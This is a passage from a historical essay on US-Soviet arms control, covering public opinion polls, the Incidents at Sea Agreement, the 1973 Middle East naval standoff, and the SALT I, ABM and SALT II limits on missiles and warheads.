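| 1967 | Outer Space Treaty | No comparable poll |
| 1968 | Non-Proliferation Treaty | No comparable poll |
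| 1969 | None; SALT talks open | 2% list nuclear war among the main problems |
| 1970 | None | No comparable poll |
| 1971 | Seabed Treaty; Accidents Measures Agreement; hotline modernisation | No comparable poll |
| 1972 | Biological Weapons Convention; Incidents at Sea Agreement; SALT I; Basic Principles | No comparable poll |
| 1973 | Agreement on the Prevention of Nuclear War | 65% expect a troubled 1974 |
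| 1974 | Threshold Test Ban Treaty; outline of SALT II | 61% expect a troubled 1975 |
| 1975 | Helsinki Final Act | No comparable poll |
| 1976 | Treaty on peaceful nuclear explosions | 43% expect a world war within ten years |
| 1977 | Convention against altering the environment as a weapon | 45% expect a troubled 1978 |
| 1978 | None | 29% think a nuclear war likely or very likely |
| 1979 | SALT II | 80% expect a troubled 1980 |

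The polls have too many gaps for a proper statistical test, but the pattern is hard to reconcile with the idea that governments cooperate when the public is afraid. In 1961, when more than half of Americans expected a world war within five years, both superpowers resumed testing. In 1972, three years after nuclear war had almost disappeared from the list of public worries, they signed more major agreements than in any other year.

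If public fear can take one year to produce the hotline and ten to produce missile limits, almost any agreement would fit the fear explanation. Some delay is reasonable because treaties take years to negotiate, so a defender of the explanation could argue that the agreements of 1972 might be a late result of the alarm of 1962.

The two treaties of the late 1960s have more obvious causes. The Outer Space Treaty of January 1967 bans nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction from orbit, the Moon and other celestial bodies. It also forbids military bases and weapon tests on celestial bodies. It does not ban conventional weapons in orbit, or missiles that pass through space on the way to a target. The United States and the Soviet Union gave up little by agreeing to it. In October 1963 both had supported a United Nations resolution against nuclear weapons in orbit, and neither had put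 any there. A bomb in orbit would have been less accurate and harder to control than a missile in a silo, so neither side badly wanted one.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of July 1968 arose from the shared worries about Germany and China that had helped produce the test ban. It defines nuclear states as those that exploded a nuclear device before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. They promise not to help other states acquire nuclear weapons. The other parties promise not to acquire them and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. In return they keep the right to civilian nuclear energy, and all parties agree to negotiate in good faith towards ending the arms race.

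A plan for a NATO nuclear fleet shared with West Germany had been a serious obstacle to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. After Washington let the plan lapse, the United States and the Soviet Union were able to present identical drafts of the treaty in August 1967. Inspections also caused them less trouble than in the test ban talks, because only countries without nuclear weapons had to accept them.

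Boyer notes that 99 states had signed the treaty by 1975, but that the countries most likely to build a bomb had not. The treaty still appealed to the superpowers, regardless of public fear, because it restricted other states far more than it restricted them.

### Fear returns, and the talks fail

By the end of the 1970s, US-Soviet relations were deteriorating. In early December 1979, weeks before the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, 80% of Americans expected 1980 to be a troubled year. Four years later, Gallup found that 52% put the chance of a world war in the next ten years at 50% or higher. *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings*, an economics paper that cites this poll, found from 1990 surveys that people who feared nuclear war more were less likely to save money, which suggests that at least some people's stated fear was real.

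Protest returned on a larger scale than in the early 1960s. Peace Magazine attributes much of the growth to President Ronald Reagan's administration, whose members spoke loosely about nuclear war. An estimated five million people demonstrated around the world in the autumn of 1983. Fallout had helped mobilise people in the 1950s, but a mass movement evidently did not need it, since by then the superpowers had not tested in the atmosphere for two decades. New American missiles in Western Europe gave people there a visible reason to protest.

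Public fear did not lead quickly to agreement. Soviet negotiators walked out of the Geneva talks on intermediate-range missiles in November 1983, when the first American ones arrived in Western Europe. Negotiations resumed in March 1985, and in December 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty eliminating their land-based missiles of intermediate and shorter range.

Fear of nuclear war could lead a voter to support more missiles, a treaty or both, so governments faced conflicting public demands. According to *American Attitudes Toward the Soviet Union and Communism*, Americans had thought President Carter too soft on Moscow and at first preferred Reagan's harder line. Fiske reports that 77% supported a freeze on nuclear weapons if both sides took part, but not a freeze by the United States alone.

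The later polls are consistent with the view that agreements reduced fear. In May and June 1987, before the treaty, 39% of Nehnevajsa's respondents thought a nuclear war likely or very likely, compared with 29% in 1978. By 1989 the share of Americans who saw at least an even chance of a world war within ten years had fallen from 52% to 29%. But the Soviet Union was changing rapidly in those years, so it is impossible to separate the treaty's effect from that of the wider thaw.

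### The exercise of November 1983

Hardly any of the millions of people protesting in public knew at the time about Able Archer 83, a NATO exercise in which headquarters staff practised the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. It took place two months after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people on board, and just before the new American missiles arrived in Europe.

Historians agree that Soviet intelligence had been looking since 1981 for signs that the West was preparing a surprise nuclear attack, under a programme known as RYAN. They also agree that the Soviet military put some nuclear-capable aircraft in East Germany and Poland on higher alert during NATO's Able Archer 83 exercise, and that Leonard Perroots, an American air force general in West Germany, saw signs of this and advised against raising the American alert in response.

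Intelligence analysts and historians disagree about whether Soviet leaders believed an attack was coming. An American intelligence estimate of May 1984 concluded that they did not. In a 1990 report, released in 2015, the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, which reviews the work of the intelligence agencies, criticised that conclusion and wrote that the United States might have put relations "on a hair trigger". The historian Simon Miles, who worked in Eastern European archives, argued in 2020 that there had been no real war scare.

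The military measures are better established than the fear behind them. Raising the alert of some aircraft is a sensible precaution during a rival's exercise and does not require a belief that war is imminent. RYAN shows that Moscow took the possibility of a surprise attack seriously, but officers abroad had an incentive to report the warning signs their superiors had asked for. It remains unclear whether Soviet leaders thought war was imminent, because the available records of what they said to each other that week are incomplete.

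### What leaders feared

Public opinion is a poor guide to what leaders felt. McNamara later said of the Cuban crisis, "I thought I might never see another Saturday night", while many of the people interviewed in Illinois thought the danger of war had fallen. Leaders knew about incidents that the public did not, and they would have had to order the use of nuclear weapons. However, the evidence for their feelings is mostly diaries, recorded conversations and memories.

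After the Cold War, General Adrian Danilevich told American interviewers about a 1972 exercise in which Brezhnev had to press a button to launch missiles with dummy warheads. Danilevich said that Brezhnev turned pale, his hand trembled, and he repeatedly asked for assurance that the launch would have no real consequences. If the account is accurate, Brezhnev was deeply afraid of nuclear war in the year he signed SALT I, when few Americans were talking about it. But the account is one man's recollection two decades later, and it does not show that Brezhnev signed out of fear.

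Leaders' fear did not reliably lead to cooperation either. The hotline messages of 10 June 1967 alarmed Johnson's advisers, but two weeks later Kosygin declined Johnson's proposal for yearly summits.

Reagan's diary, written at the time, is better evidence than a memory. On 18 November 1983, a week after Able Archer, he described the Soviets as "so paranoid about being attacked" that Washington should tell them nobody intended to attack. In January 1984 he gave a speech calling for dialogue. He may have been reacting to reports of Soviet alarm, to the public protests or to advisers who already wanted talks, and his diary does not show which mattered most. His change of tone did not by itself bring a treaty, which became possible in February 1987, when the new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, stopped insisting that any agreement on missiles in Europe must also limit Reagan's missile defence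 programme.

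## Rules for ships at sea and principles for superpowers

Naval officers worried that a collision or a mock attack between two warships could lead to real shooting. On 25 May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on rules to prevent such incidents. Four days later Nixon and Brezhnev signed a declaration on how the superpowers should treat each other, and in June 1973 they added a pledge to prevent nuclear war. The Yom Kippur War tested all three agreements that October.

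### Collisions and mock attacks

The Cuban crisis helped create the danger at sea. American warships forced three of the four Soviet submarines sent to Cuba to surface, and the Soviet navy could do little about the blockade. Goldstein and Zhukov (2004) drew on Russian diaries and memoirs in *A Tale of Two Fleets* to show how Moscow then built a fleet that could operate far from home. After 1964, Moscow kept a growing number of ships in the Mediterranean, which the US Navy and its NATO allies had dominated until then.

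Before 1960 the most dangerous encounters were mostly in the air, because American aircraft flew spying missions along Soviet borders and sometimes across them. *Managing Sino-U.S. Air and Naval Interactions* (Redden and Saunders, 2012) cites an estimate that more than 200 American airmen died in such incidents. During the 1960s the most dangerous encounters were mostly at sea, where ships bumped each other on purpose, aircraft flew low over decks, and crews rehearsed attacks on each other's vessels.

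*The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* (Pedrozo, 2012) describes two of these encounters. In the Sea of Japan, Soviet warships collided with the destroyer USS *Walker* as it tried to keep them from disrupting flights from an American aircraft carrier. On 25 May 1968, a Soviet bomber made several close passes of the carrier USS *Essex* in the Norwegian Sea. The bomber crashed while attempting another pass, killing its whole crew.

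The United States had proposed talks in March 1968, but the Soviet Union did not accept until November 1970. In between, incidents fell sharply for about a year without any agreement, then rose again in 1970, when the Soviet navy held a worldwide exercise with more than 200 ships. That September, during a civil war in Jordan, Soviet ships moved missiles onto their launchers in full view of the US Sixth Fleet. American escorts followed the ships closely, with orders to be ready to destroy most of the missiles before the Soviets could fire.

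Redden and Saunders think fear of escalation was probably the main reason for the agreement, though they admit that they cannot rank the reasons precisely from the evidence. A Soviet interpreter said privately during the talks that his admirals doubted whether some of their young captains were mature enough, or skilled enough at ship-handling, for close encounters. The two navies were also spying on each other in increasingly similar ways, so each had ships that the other could harass. The Soviet navy may also have wanted the prestige of dealing with the Americans as an equal, which no other Soviet service could claim.

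According to Smith's *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, naval staffs completed the negotiations in just two nine-day sessions, away from political attention. They met in Moscow in October 1971 and in Washington the following May. John Warner, the US secretary of the navy, and Admiral Sergei Gorshkov, the head of the Soviet navy, signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement during Nixon's visit to Moscow. It took effect the same day, without a Senate vote like the one Kennedy had given up so much to win in 1963.

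### What the naval rules required

The agreement told captains and pilots what to do when they met:

- Ships had to stay well clear of each other to avoid collisions, and could not manoeuvre in ways that hindered the other side's formations.
- Ships watching the other side had to keep a safe distance and avoid "embarrassing or endangering" the vessels they were watching.
- Ships had to keep out of the way of vessels that were launching or recovering aircraft, or taking on supplies at sea.
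- Ships could not simulate attacks, launch objects towards passing ships or shine lights on their bridges.
- Aircraft could not simulate attacks, perform aerobatics over ships or drop objects dangerously close to them.
- Both sides had to use agreed signals, and give advance warning of activities that would endanger ships or aircraft.

The ban on simulated attacks covered aiming guns, missile launchers and torpedo tubes (Raynova, 2016, *Avoiding and Managing Hazardous Incidents in the Euro Atlantic Area Annex*). The signals let a ship announce, for example, that it was towing survey equipment and could not easily turn. The rules set no minimum distance, so each captain had to judge what "well clear" meant.

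These rules would have covered much of the American behaviour that, in Ketov's account, alarmed the captain of the submarine B-59 after it surfaced in 1962. But the agreement had few rules for submerged submarines beyond requiring ships to show warning signals when exercising with them.

The 1972 text protected only military vessels from mock attacks. A protocol signed in Washington on 22 May 1973 extended the ban to civilian ships. This mattered particularly to Moscow, which had a large merchant fleet and too few warships to protect it.

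Officers from the two navies met every year, alternately in Washington and Moscow, to go through their complaints. Between meetings, they could protest through the naval attachés at the embassies. Hampton Roads Naval Museum (2018) says the agreement succeeded partly because naval officers managed it, including men who might have to apply the rules at sea. The meetings were also social occasions, and in 1979 the visiting Soviet officers toured New York and Newport.

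Navy Secretary John Lehman described in 1983 how the reviews worked. The Americans would raise a recurring type of Soviet harassment, "and those practices stopped". The Soviets complained about how American fighters approached their bombers, and the US Navy changed its procedures. Winkler (2022) quotes these remarks in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* and records that the navies held the review even in 1980, after the invasion of Afghanistan.

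The figures for the agreement's effect are less solid than this testimony. Pedrozo writes that incidents fell from 100 a year to 40 within two years. He takes the numbers from a 2009 article on the South China Sea by Eric McVadon, a retired American admiral. Pedrozo does not define an incident or count serious ones separately, so his figures do not show whether collisions fell as much as minor harassment.

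The size of the decline also depends on the starting year. Incidents had already fallen once in 1968 and 1969, so part of a later decline could have been a return to normal after the busy year of 1970. The count also depends on how often the fleets met and which incidents captains reported. It is unclear whether the figure of 40 includes the aiming of weapons during October 1973. Warner also wrote that the agreement had greatly reduced incidents, although he had an interest in its reputation. The accounts agree that encounters became safer, but how much safer is uncertain.

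### Two readings of the Basic Principles

The American Presidency Project's *Basic Principles of Relations Between the United States of America* reproduces the twelve-point declaration of 29 May 1972. The declaration commits both governments to do "their utmost to avoid military confrontations" and always to exercise restraint. They also promised to do everything in their power to prevent conflicts that would increase international tension.

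The Soviet Union had drafted the declaration, and the United States accepted it without significant changes. According to American Foreign Relations' *Superpower Diplomacy*, the declaration glossed over the interests that divided the two countries and was bound to disappoint. The two governments emphasised different sentences in the text.

The declaration made peaceful relations depend on recognising each side's security interests "based on the principle of equality". Soviet leaders valued this wording because they took it to confirm that the United States accepted their country as a superpower with the same right to have allies and influence abroad. The declaration also referred to "peaceful coexistence", which in Soviet usage ruled out war with the West but allowed Moscow to keep supporting friendly governments and revolutionary movements.

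Washington stressed the declaration's statement that efforts to gain "unilateral advantage at the expense of the other, directly or indirectly" were inconsistent with good relations. American officials took this to mean that Moscow should not exploit conflicts in the Third World. The word "indirectly" supports their reading, since it seems to cover gains made through allies. But the declaration did not define an advantage. It also did not affect either side's existing obligations to other countries, so Moscow could continue to arm Egypt and Syria while claiming to respect the declaration. The two governments later disagreed over how it applied to Angola and the Horn of Africa.

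### The pledge to prevent nuclear war

The Agreement on the Prevention of Nuclear War, signed on 22 June 1973, began as a more radical Soviet proposal in 1972 that the United States and the Soviet Union renounce the use of nuclear weapons against each other. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, thought this was a trap. NATO relied on American nuclear weapons to offset the larger Soviet conventional forces in Europe, and China would suspect that the superpowers were conspiring against it.

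Kissinger spent more than a year changing the draft, with help from the British diplomat Thomas Brimelow. The final text, published by the Federation of American Scientists, contains no promise to give up using nuclear weapons. Both governments agreed not to threaten or use force against each other, each other's allies or other countries if this might endanger international peace. If any conflict seemed to risk nuclear war between them, they had to "immediately enter into urgent consultations". The agreement did not affect the right of self-defence or commitments to allies.

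Kissinger later called the agreement a "somewhat banal statement" and only "marginally useful", and doubted that it had been "worth the effort". He saw some value in the condition that both sides refrain from force, because in his view the Soviet Union could no longer turn on NATO or the Middle East without breaking the agreement. War in the Middle East tested this condition within four months.

### The pledges in October 1973

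Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October. Under the Basic Principles, Moscow should arguably have tried to stop them or warned Washington, though the text did not explicitly require a warning. Moscow's duty depended partly on what it knew. Goldstein and Zhukov write that the Arab governments hid the date from the Kremlin until 4 October. Brezhnev then told Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, that the decision to fight was for the Arabs alone but that Egypt could count on Soviet support.

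Weinland (1978), in *Superpower Naval Diplomacy in the October 1973 Arab-Israeli War*, a paper from an American naval research centre, concluded from circumstantial evidence that Soviet leaders knew by mid-September at the latest that an attack was coming and roughly when. He also thought they had helped prepare it, partly because Soviet ships had carried Moroccan troops to Syria in April and July.

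The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Moscow could have expected a war without knowing the day. Weinland notes that the Soviets claimed to have warned Washington. Moving Moroccan troops could have been meant to support an ally's defences as well as to prepare an attack, so the evidence that Moscow helped with the offensive is weaker than the evidence that it knew the offensive was coming.

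Once the fighting began, both superpowers supplied their own side. The Soviet Union started sending equipment to Egypt and Syria on 9 October and placed three airborne divisions on alert on 11 October. The United States began a major airlift to Israel on 13 October. But they also consulted each other. Kissinger flew to Moscow on 20 October, and the two governments jointly sponsored the cease-fire resolution that the Security Council passed two days later.

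The cease-fire failed on the Egyptian front as an encircled Egyptian army tried to break out and Israel continued to advance. The fighting led to Brezhnev's message of 24 October and the American alert. The 1973 agreement required urgent consultation and prohibited threats of force. Brezhnev could present his proposal for a joint force as the required consultation, while Washington could see his warning that he might act alone as a prohibited threat. The agreement named no one to decide between these readings. The crisis eased when Israel halted its advance on 25 October, but the pledges had done little to restrain either side when an ally was losing.

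### The fleets in the Mediterranean

Meanwhile, the US and Soviet fleets in the Mediterranean were close enough to destroy much of each other within minutes. The US Navy had 48 warships there on 6 October. The Soviet squadron, including support vessels, grew from 52 ships on 4 October to 69 ten days later. When war broke out, it could fire 20 anti-ship missiles in its first salvo.

Each side had a reason to shoot first. The Soviet squadron had almost no air cover, and its officers expected American aircraft to sink their ships unless they hit the carriers before the planes took off. Captain Yevgenii Semenov, a staff officer in the squadron, had written in his diary that January, "We are kamikazes." The American carriers were easy targets because Washington had ordered them to stay in a fixed area south of Crete to signal concern.

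Admiral Daniel Murphy, who commanded the Sixth Fleet, later said that if he had seen the Soviets preparing to strike, he would have had no time to consult Washington. He planned to sink every Soviet warship left in the Mediterranean if his fleet survived the first exchange, according to The World's *The little-known US-Soviet confrontation during Yom Kippur War* (2012). His Soviet counterpart, Admiral Yevgenii Volobuyev, deliberately kept the Americans nervous. Once, his crews dropped a grenade into the water as if signalling to a submarine, and the Americans increased their search flights.

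Some of the danger came from countries outside the naval agreement. Israeli forces accidentally sank a Soviet merchant ship in a Syrian port on 11 October. Moscow then allowed its captains to fire on Israeli forces that threatened Soviet transports, and two Soviet ships shot at Israeli jets on 16 October.

On 19 October Murphy invoked the agreement in a semaphore message to Volobuyev, asking the Soviets to follow its rules and stop aiming guns and missiles at American ships. The State Department also complained to the Soviet foreign ministry. Volobuyev's staff believed that American aircraft were breaking the rules just as often, but the naval staff in Moscow ordered the squadron to comply more closely. According to Goldstein and Zhukov, the improvement did not last.

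On 26 October, after the land war had stopped, Soviet ships began intensive anti-carrier exercises, using the American task groups as targets. If the crews aimed weapons or made mock attack runs, they broke the agreement's main prohibition. Washington let its ships move freely again on 30 October. Naval War College Review (2021) says that Admiral Elmo Zumwalt, the head of the US Navy, ordered them west to reduce the risk of provocation.

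Pedrozo nevertheless writes that there were no serious incidents between the two navies during the war, and partly credits the agreement. His claim is compatible with the Russian evidence if "serious" means collisions or shots between American and Soviet ships. The rules against collisions seem to have held, while those against aiming weapons did not. It is hard to say how much the agreement contributed, because both fleets also had strong reasons to avoid a battle that might spread.

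American officials took that possibility seriously. The CIA's *Outcomes of Hypothetical US-Soviet Naval Engagements During the 1973 Middle East Crisis* (1974), requested by the defence secretary, James Schlesinger, examined how such a battle might have gone. The analysts had to assume that it would remain local and non-nuclear, though nobody could be sure it would.

### Why the naval rules met less trouble

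Murphy could complain about a specific act that both sides had already agreed to forbid. A captain can see whether a gun is pointing at his ship, and he can answer misconduct in kind. But Washington could not show that the Soviets were seeking "unilateral advantage" by delivering arms without first settling what Moscow was entitled to do in the Middle East. The naval agreement also provided for yearly meetings of people who understood the disputed manoeuvres, while the Basic Principles provided only for further talks between leaders, who had broader reasons to quarrel.

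Both navies also wanted their ships to return safely from watching each other. But in the Middle East, an advantage for Egypt was often a loss for Israel, and neither superpower could hold back without risking its influence over an ally. Egypt already suspected that Moscow cared more about détente than about helping it recover the land it had lost in 1967.

A sceptic could reply that the naval rules survived because they required so little. They did not limit the size of either fleet, its weapons or where it could sail, and both sides could keep shadowing and spying. In January 1973, less than eight months after the signing, American ships forced a Soviet submarine to the surface south of Crete. When tensions rose that October, Soviet crews aimed their weapons despite the rules. Some of the rules also repeated ordinary maritime law. In 2011 a journalist asked Admiral Gary Roughead, then head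 of the US Navy, about a similar agreement with China, and he said the international rules against collisions were enough.

This argument explains much of the agreement's durability. But the rules required both sides to give up useful forms of intimidation, such as disrupting flights from a carrier, and ordinary collision rules did not cover mock attacks by aircraft. Lehman's examples suggest that each navy changed its behaviour when the other complained, so the agreement could make an accidental battle less likely without limiting the size of either fleet.

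The rules for ships at sea depended on both sides accepting surveillance, as the later American experience with China shows. Chinese vessels repeatedly obstructed American surveillance ships between 2001 and 2009, even though international rules for avoiding collisions already existed. Redden and Saunders conclude that those rules were adequate, but that China objected to the surveillance itself and accepted some risk to stop it. The American and Soviet navies both wanted to keep watching each other, so they could agree on how to do it safely. Their governments had no similar shared interest when it came to supporting allies in the Middle East, and more precise wording in the Basic Principles would probably not have created one.

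## Limits on missiles: SALT I, the ABM Treaty and SALT II

On 26 May 1972, the day after the naval agreement, Nixon and Brezhnev signed the first limits on long-range nuclear missiles. SALT I consisted of two documents. The ABM Treaty restricted defences against missiles and had no end date. The Interim Agreement froze the number of offensive missile launchers (silos on land and tubes in submarines) for five years. Neither document limited the number of warheads, and both countries more than doubled theirs during the 1970s.

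### What made limits possible

In 1962 the United States had several times as many long-range missiles as the Soviet Union, so a freeze would have left Moscow far behind. The United States later stopped at 1,054 land-based missiles while the Soviet Union kept building. According to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*, the Soviet number grew from about 1,000 to 1,500 during the talks. By 1972 the two sides had reached rough parity. The Soviet Union had more launchers and the United States had more warheads and bombers, so neither would be accepting a freeze from a weaker position. The Cuban crisis may have contributed indirectly by showing Moscow the disadvantages of inferiority.

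Satellites made the limits verifiable without the on-site inspections that had caused so much trouble in the test ban talks, because silos take many months to dig and submarines are hard to hide during construction. Under Article XII of the ABM Treaty, reproduced by the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library, the two governments promised not to interfere with each other's national technical means of verification, such as satellites, or to deliberately hide weapons from them. Relying on satellites also restricted what the governments could limit. Satellite photographs could show how many silos there were, but not how many warheads each missile carried. Missiles on trucks were also hard to count. The United States wanted to ban them but settled for a formal statement that deploying them would be inconsistent with the agreement's aims.

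The cost of missile defence gave both sides a reason to limit it. Maurer (2018) explains in *The Purposes of Arms Control* that President Johnson was already paying for the Vietnam War and his social programmes, and did not want an expensive ABM race as well. Nixon did want a missile defence, and in March 1969 his defence secretary, Melvin Laird, proposed Safeguard, a system with a dozen sites. That August the Senate split 50–50 on its first phase, and the vice-president cast the deciding vote. Laird and his deputy, David Packard, concluded that Congress would not pay for twelve sites soon, so they favoured limiting the Soviet Union to the two that Congress had approved. In April 1970 the United States proposed one or two sites for each side, and Moscow accepted the idea at once.

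The American opening to China gave Moscow another reason to improve relations with Washington. Soviet and Chinese troops had fought on their border in 1969. Kissinger secretly visited Beijing in July 1971, and Nixon went there in February 1972, three months before the Moscow summit. But the Soviet Union had accepted low limits on ABMs more than a year before Kissinger's trip, and in May 1971 Moscow and Washington had announced that they would work on defensive and offensive limits together. Moscow may have seen the opening to China coming, but the opening explains the timing of the summit better than it explains the terms of the agreements.

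### Why limit defences?

Missile defences are meant to protect people, but limiting them makes sense because they could prompt a rival to build more missiles. Suppose a government wants to be sure that 200 of its warheads could reach the other country even after suffering a surprise attack. If the other country has no defences, 200 surviving warheads are enough. If it builds 500 interceptors, and each can destroy one warhead, the government needs 700 to survive. The other country sees the larger arsenal and wants more interceptors.

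Defences could also make a crisis more dangerous. A hundred interceptors would do little against a first strike of 1,000 warheads, but they might stop most of the 100 that a badly damaged enemy could fire back. A government with such a defence might be more tempted to attack, and its rival, fearing this, would have a reason to fire before it lost its missiles. Thomas Schelling and other arms control theorists therefore argued that both countries were safer if neither could protect its cities.

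The treaty allowed each side two ABM sites, one around its capital and one at a field of land-based missiles. Each site could have up to 100 interceptors. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation (2017) notes that the sites had to be at least 1,300 kilometres apart, so that they could not form a regional defence. New early-warning radars had to be on each country's borders and face outwards, which made them less useful for guiding interceptors over its interior.

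In 1974 the two governments cut the allowance to one site each. The Soviet Union kept its defences around Moscow. The United States chose to defend a missile field in North Dakota, but closed the site in 1976, a few months after completing it. A hundred interceptors could have stopped at most about 1% of the American warheads of 1980, so neither side needed more missiles just to get past the other's defences.

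### The freeze on launchers

The Interim Agreement set unequal ceilings, as listed in the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*.

| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Silos for land-based missiles | 1,054 | 1,618 |
| Submarine tubes, starting level | 656 | 740 |
| Submarine tubes, maximum | 710 | 950 |
| Modern missile submarines, maximum | 44 | 62 |

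Either side could exceed its starting level at sea only by dismantling an older launcher for each new submarine tube. The starting levels on land and at sea total 1,710 launchers for the United States and 2,358 for the Soviet Union, which had 38% more.

American officials accepted this because the freeze stopped Soviet construction that the United States was not matching. *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972), American briefing notes on the agreement, estimated that at the current rate of construction the Soviet Union could have 80 to 85 modern missile submarines within five years. The next American submarine could not be ready before 1978. The notes conceded that Moscow might not have planned to build more land-based missiles, but argued that it now could not do so without breaking the agreement.

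The freeze also left out weapons in which the United States was ahead. NATO (1973) told its members that the agreement did not limit bombers or cruise missiles, and that its only important restriction on quality was on the size of silos. Neither side could convert silos for light missiles into silos for heavy ones, but they had not agreed on what counted as heavy. The Soviet Union was therefore able to replace many small single-warhead missiles with the larger UR-100N, which carried six warheads.

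### Where complaints went

Article XIII of the ABM Treaty set up the Standing Consultative Commission to deal with questions about compliance. Officials from both sides met in private, normally twice a year in Geneva, and also worked out procedures for dismantling old weapons. The commission had no inspectors and could not rule on disputes or impose penalties, so it depended on each government's willingness to explain its actions.

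In 1973, for example, the United States asked about new Soviet silos of an unusual design, which might have been for extra missiles. The Soviets said the silos were command posts for launching missiles, and American analysts eventually accepted this. The Soviets complained that shelters the US Air Force put over its silos during construction work blocked the view from space, and the Air Force later changed the shelters.

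According to an American account published by the Federation of American Scientists, whenever the United States raised a question, the Soviet activity stopped or further information settled the concern. In 1977 both governments reviewed the ABM Treaty and agreed that it was working and needed no amendment. The American account may be too favourable, since the officials who negotiated and ran the agreements had an interest in their success. But the Soviet agreement in 1977 suggests that neither side then thought the remaining complaints serious enough to threaten the treaty. As with the yearly naval reviews, specialists could discuss a specific silo or radar without reopening the wider disputes between their governments.

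### More warheads without more launchers

A MIRVed missile carries several warheads and releases them one by one towards different targets. The United States began deploying the land-based Minuteman III, with three warheads, in 1970. According to the Naval Submarine League, the United States added Poseidon, a submarine missile that could carry ten, in 1971.

The United States had 1,000 Minuteman missiles, which originally carried one warhead each. It replaced 550 of them with Minuteman IIIs, which carried three each. This raised the number of Minuteman warheads to 2,100 without any new silos. The increase at sea was larger. The Navy converted 31 submarines to carry 16 Poseidon missiles each, and these 496 missiles could carry up to 4,960 warheads.

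MIRVs also made it easier to imagine a successful first strike. Planners usually assumed that an attacker would aim two warheads at each silo, in case one failed. If both sides have 1,000 missiles with one warhead each, an attacker would need 2,000 missiles to target every silo this way. If each missile carries ten warheads, the attacker needs only 200 and can hold back the other 800. In the late 1970s, Americans who worried about their silos often said that the Soviet Union could destroy 90% of the missiles in them with as few as 210 of its own. With ten warheads each, 210 missiles could send almost exactly two warheads to each of the 1,054 American silos.

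The two governments had a chance to ban MIRVs in 1970, before either had many. The Americans proposed a ban on testing and deployment, but it required on-site inspections that Moscow was almost certain to refuse. The Soviets proposed a ban on production but not testing. The United States had already tested its MIRVs and the Soviet Union had not, so each proposal favored the country that made it. Neither side pressed the matter much further.

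According to the Pentagon's annual reports to Congress, the United States had about 4,000 strategic warheads (those on long-range missiles and bombers) at the end of 1970, and the Soviet Union had about 1,800. For the start of 1980, the reports give about 9,200 and 6,000. Norris and Cochran (1997), in *US - USSR/Russian Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces*, consider these figures too low for both countries, partly because they understate what bombers could carry. A paper written shortly before SALT II was complete, and published online by the Nautilus Institute (2012), gives more than 10,000 American warheads and more than 5,000 Soviet ones.

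Podvig (2008), in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, uses Soviet archives to list Soviet land-based missiles by type and year. His list omits the oldest missiles. The warhead totals below were calculated by multiplying his number of missiles of each type by the number of separate targets one such missile could attack.

| | 1970 | 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| American strategic warheads | about 4,000 | 9,200 |
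| Soviet strategic warheads | about 1,800 | 6,000 |
| American land-based launchers | 1,054 | 1,054 |
| Soviet land-based launchers | 1,254 | 1,398 |
| Soviet land-based warheads | about 1,250 | about 5,450 |

Soviet launchers on land increased by 11% during the decade, while the warheads on them more than quadrupled.

### Vladivostok and SALT II

The next agreement dealt with some of these gaps. In November 1974 Ford and Brezhnev met at Vladivostok, on the Soviet Pacific coast, and agreed on equal totals. Each side could have 2,400 land-based launchers, submarine launchers and heavy bombers combined, up to 1,320 of them with MIRVs, according to a treaty summary held by the Aerospace Corporation (2021). Moscow gave up its demand to count American aircraft based in Europe, and Washington accepted that the Soviet Union would keep its larger missiles.

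The MIRV ceiling was too high to restrain either country soon. The Soviet Union had only ten land-based MIRVed missiles in 1974, by Podvig's figures. The United States never needed more than 1,046 launchers for its Minuteman IIIs and Poseidons.

Carter and Brezhnev signed SALT II in June 1979. Its ceilings counted launchers and aircraft, not warheads:

- 2,400 launchers and heavy bombers in total, falling to 2,250 from 1 January 1981;
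- within that total, 1,320 MIRVed missiles and bombers with long-range cruise missiles;
- within the 1,320, 1,200 MIRVed missiles;
- within the 1,200, 820 MIRVed missiles on land.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT II)* adds that no land-based missile could carry more than ten warheads. Existing types could carry no more warheads than had already been tested on them. The treaty was to last until the end of 1985. A protocol lasting until the end of 1981 postponed a decision on mobile missiles and on long-range cruise missiles based on land or at sea.

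The lower total would have required real cuts only from the Soviet Union, which had more than 2,500 launchers and bombers and would have had to scrap at least 250. The limits on warheads per missile mattered more. If the Soviet Union filled its allowance of 820 MIRVed land-based missiles with its 308 heaviest missiles, at ten warheads each, and 512 smaller ones, at six each, it would have 6,152 MIRVed warheads on land. That was more than it had in 1980, but some American intelligence projections put its land-based total at 14,000 warheads by the mid-1980s. The Senate never voted on the treaty.

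### Did SALT make the race predictable?

Supporters of SALT argued that it let each government plan for a known number of enemy launchers instead of the worst case. The launcher figures support this argument, since the American number on land did not change between 1970 and 1980 and the Soviet number stayed well below its ceiling. SALT II also seems to have influenced Soviet planning, although it never took legal effect. The treaty set a limit of 820 on land-based launchers for missiles with MIRVs, and it counted every launcher built for a type of missile that had been tested with them. By Podvig's figures, the Soviet Union had 818 of these launchers in 1985.

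The agreements did much less to make the quality of missiles predictable. Analysts measure accuracy by the radius of the circle within which half the warheads would land. A warhead's power to destroy a silo is inversely proportional to the square of this radius, but it increases only with about the two-thirds power of the warhead's explosive force. Halving the radius therefore increases this power about as much as making the explosion eight times larger.

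SALT let Washington know how many silos the Soviet Union had, but no treaty limited missile accuracy, and American intelligence misjudged it. American analysts credited the improved Soviet missiles tested from 1977 with an accuracy of 220 to 280 metres. Soviet planners used their own test results and put it at 350 to 400. A warhead with an accuracy of 250 metres would be about two and a half times as effective against a silo as one with an accuracy of 400. Podvig concludes that it took the Soviet Union until 1991 to barely reach the ability to destroy American silos that American intelligence had credited it with a decade earlier.

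### Did Washington use SALT to compete?

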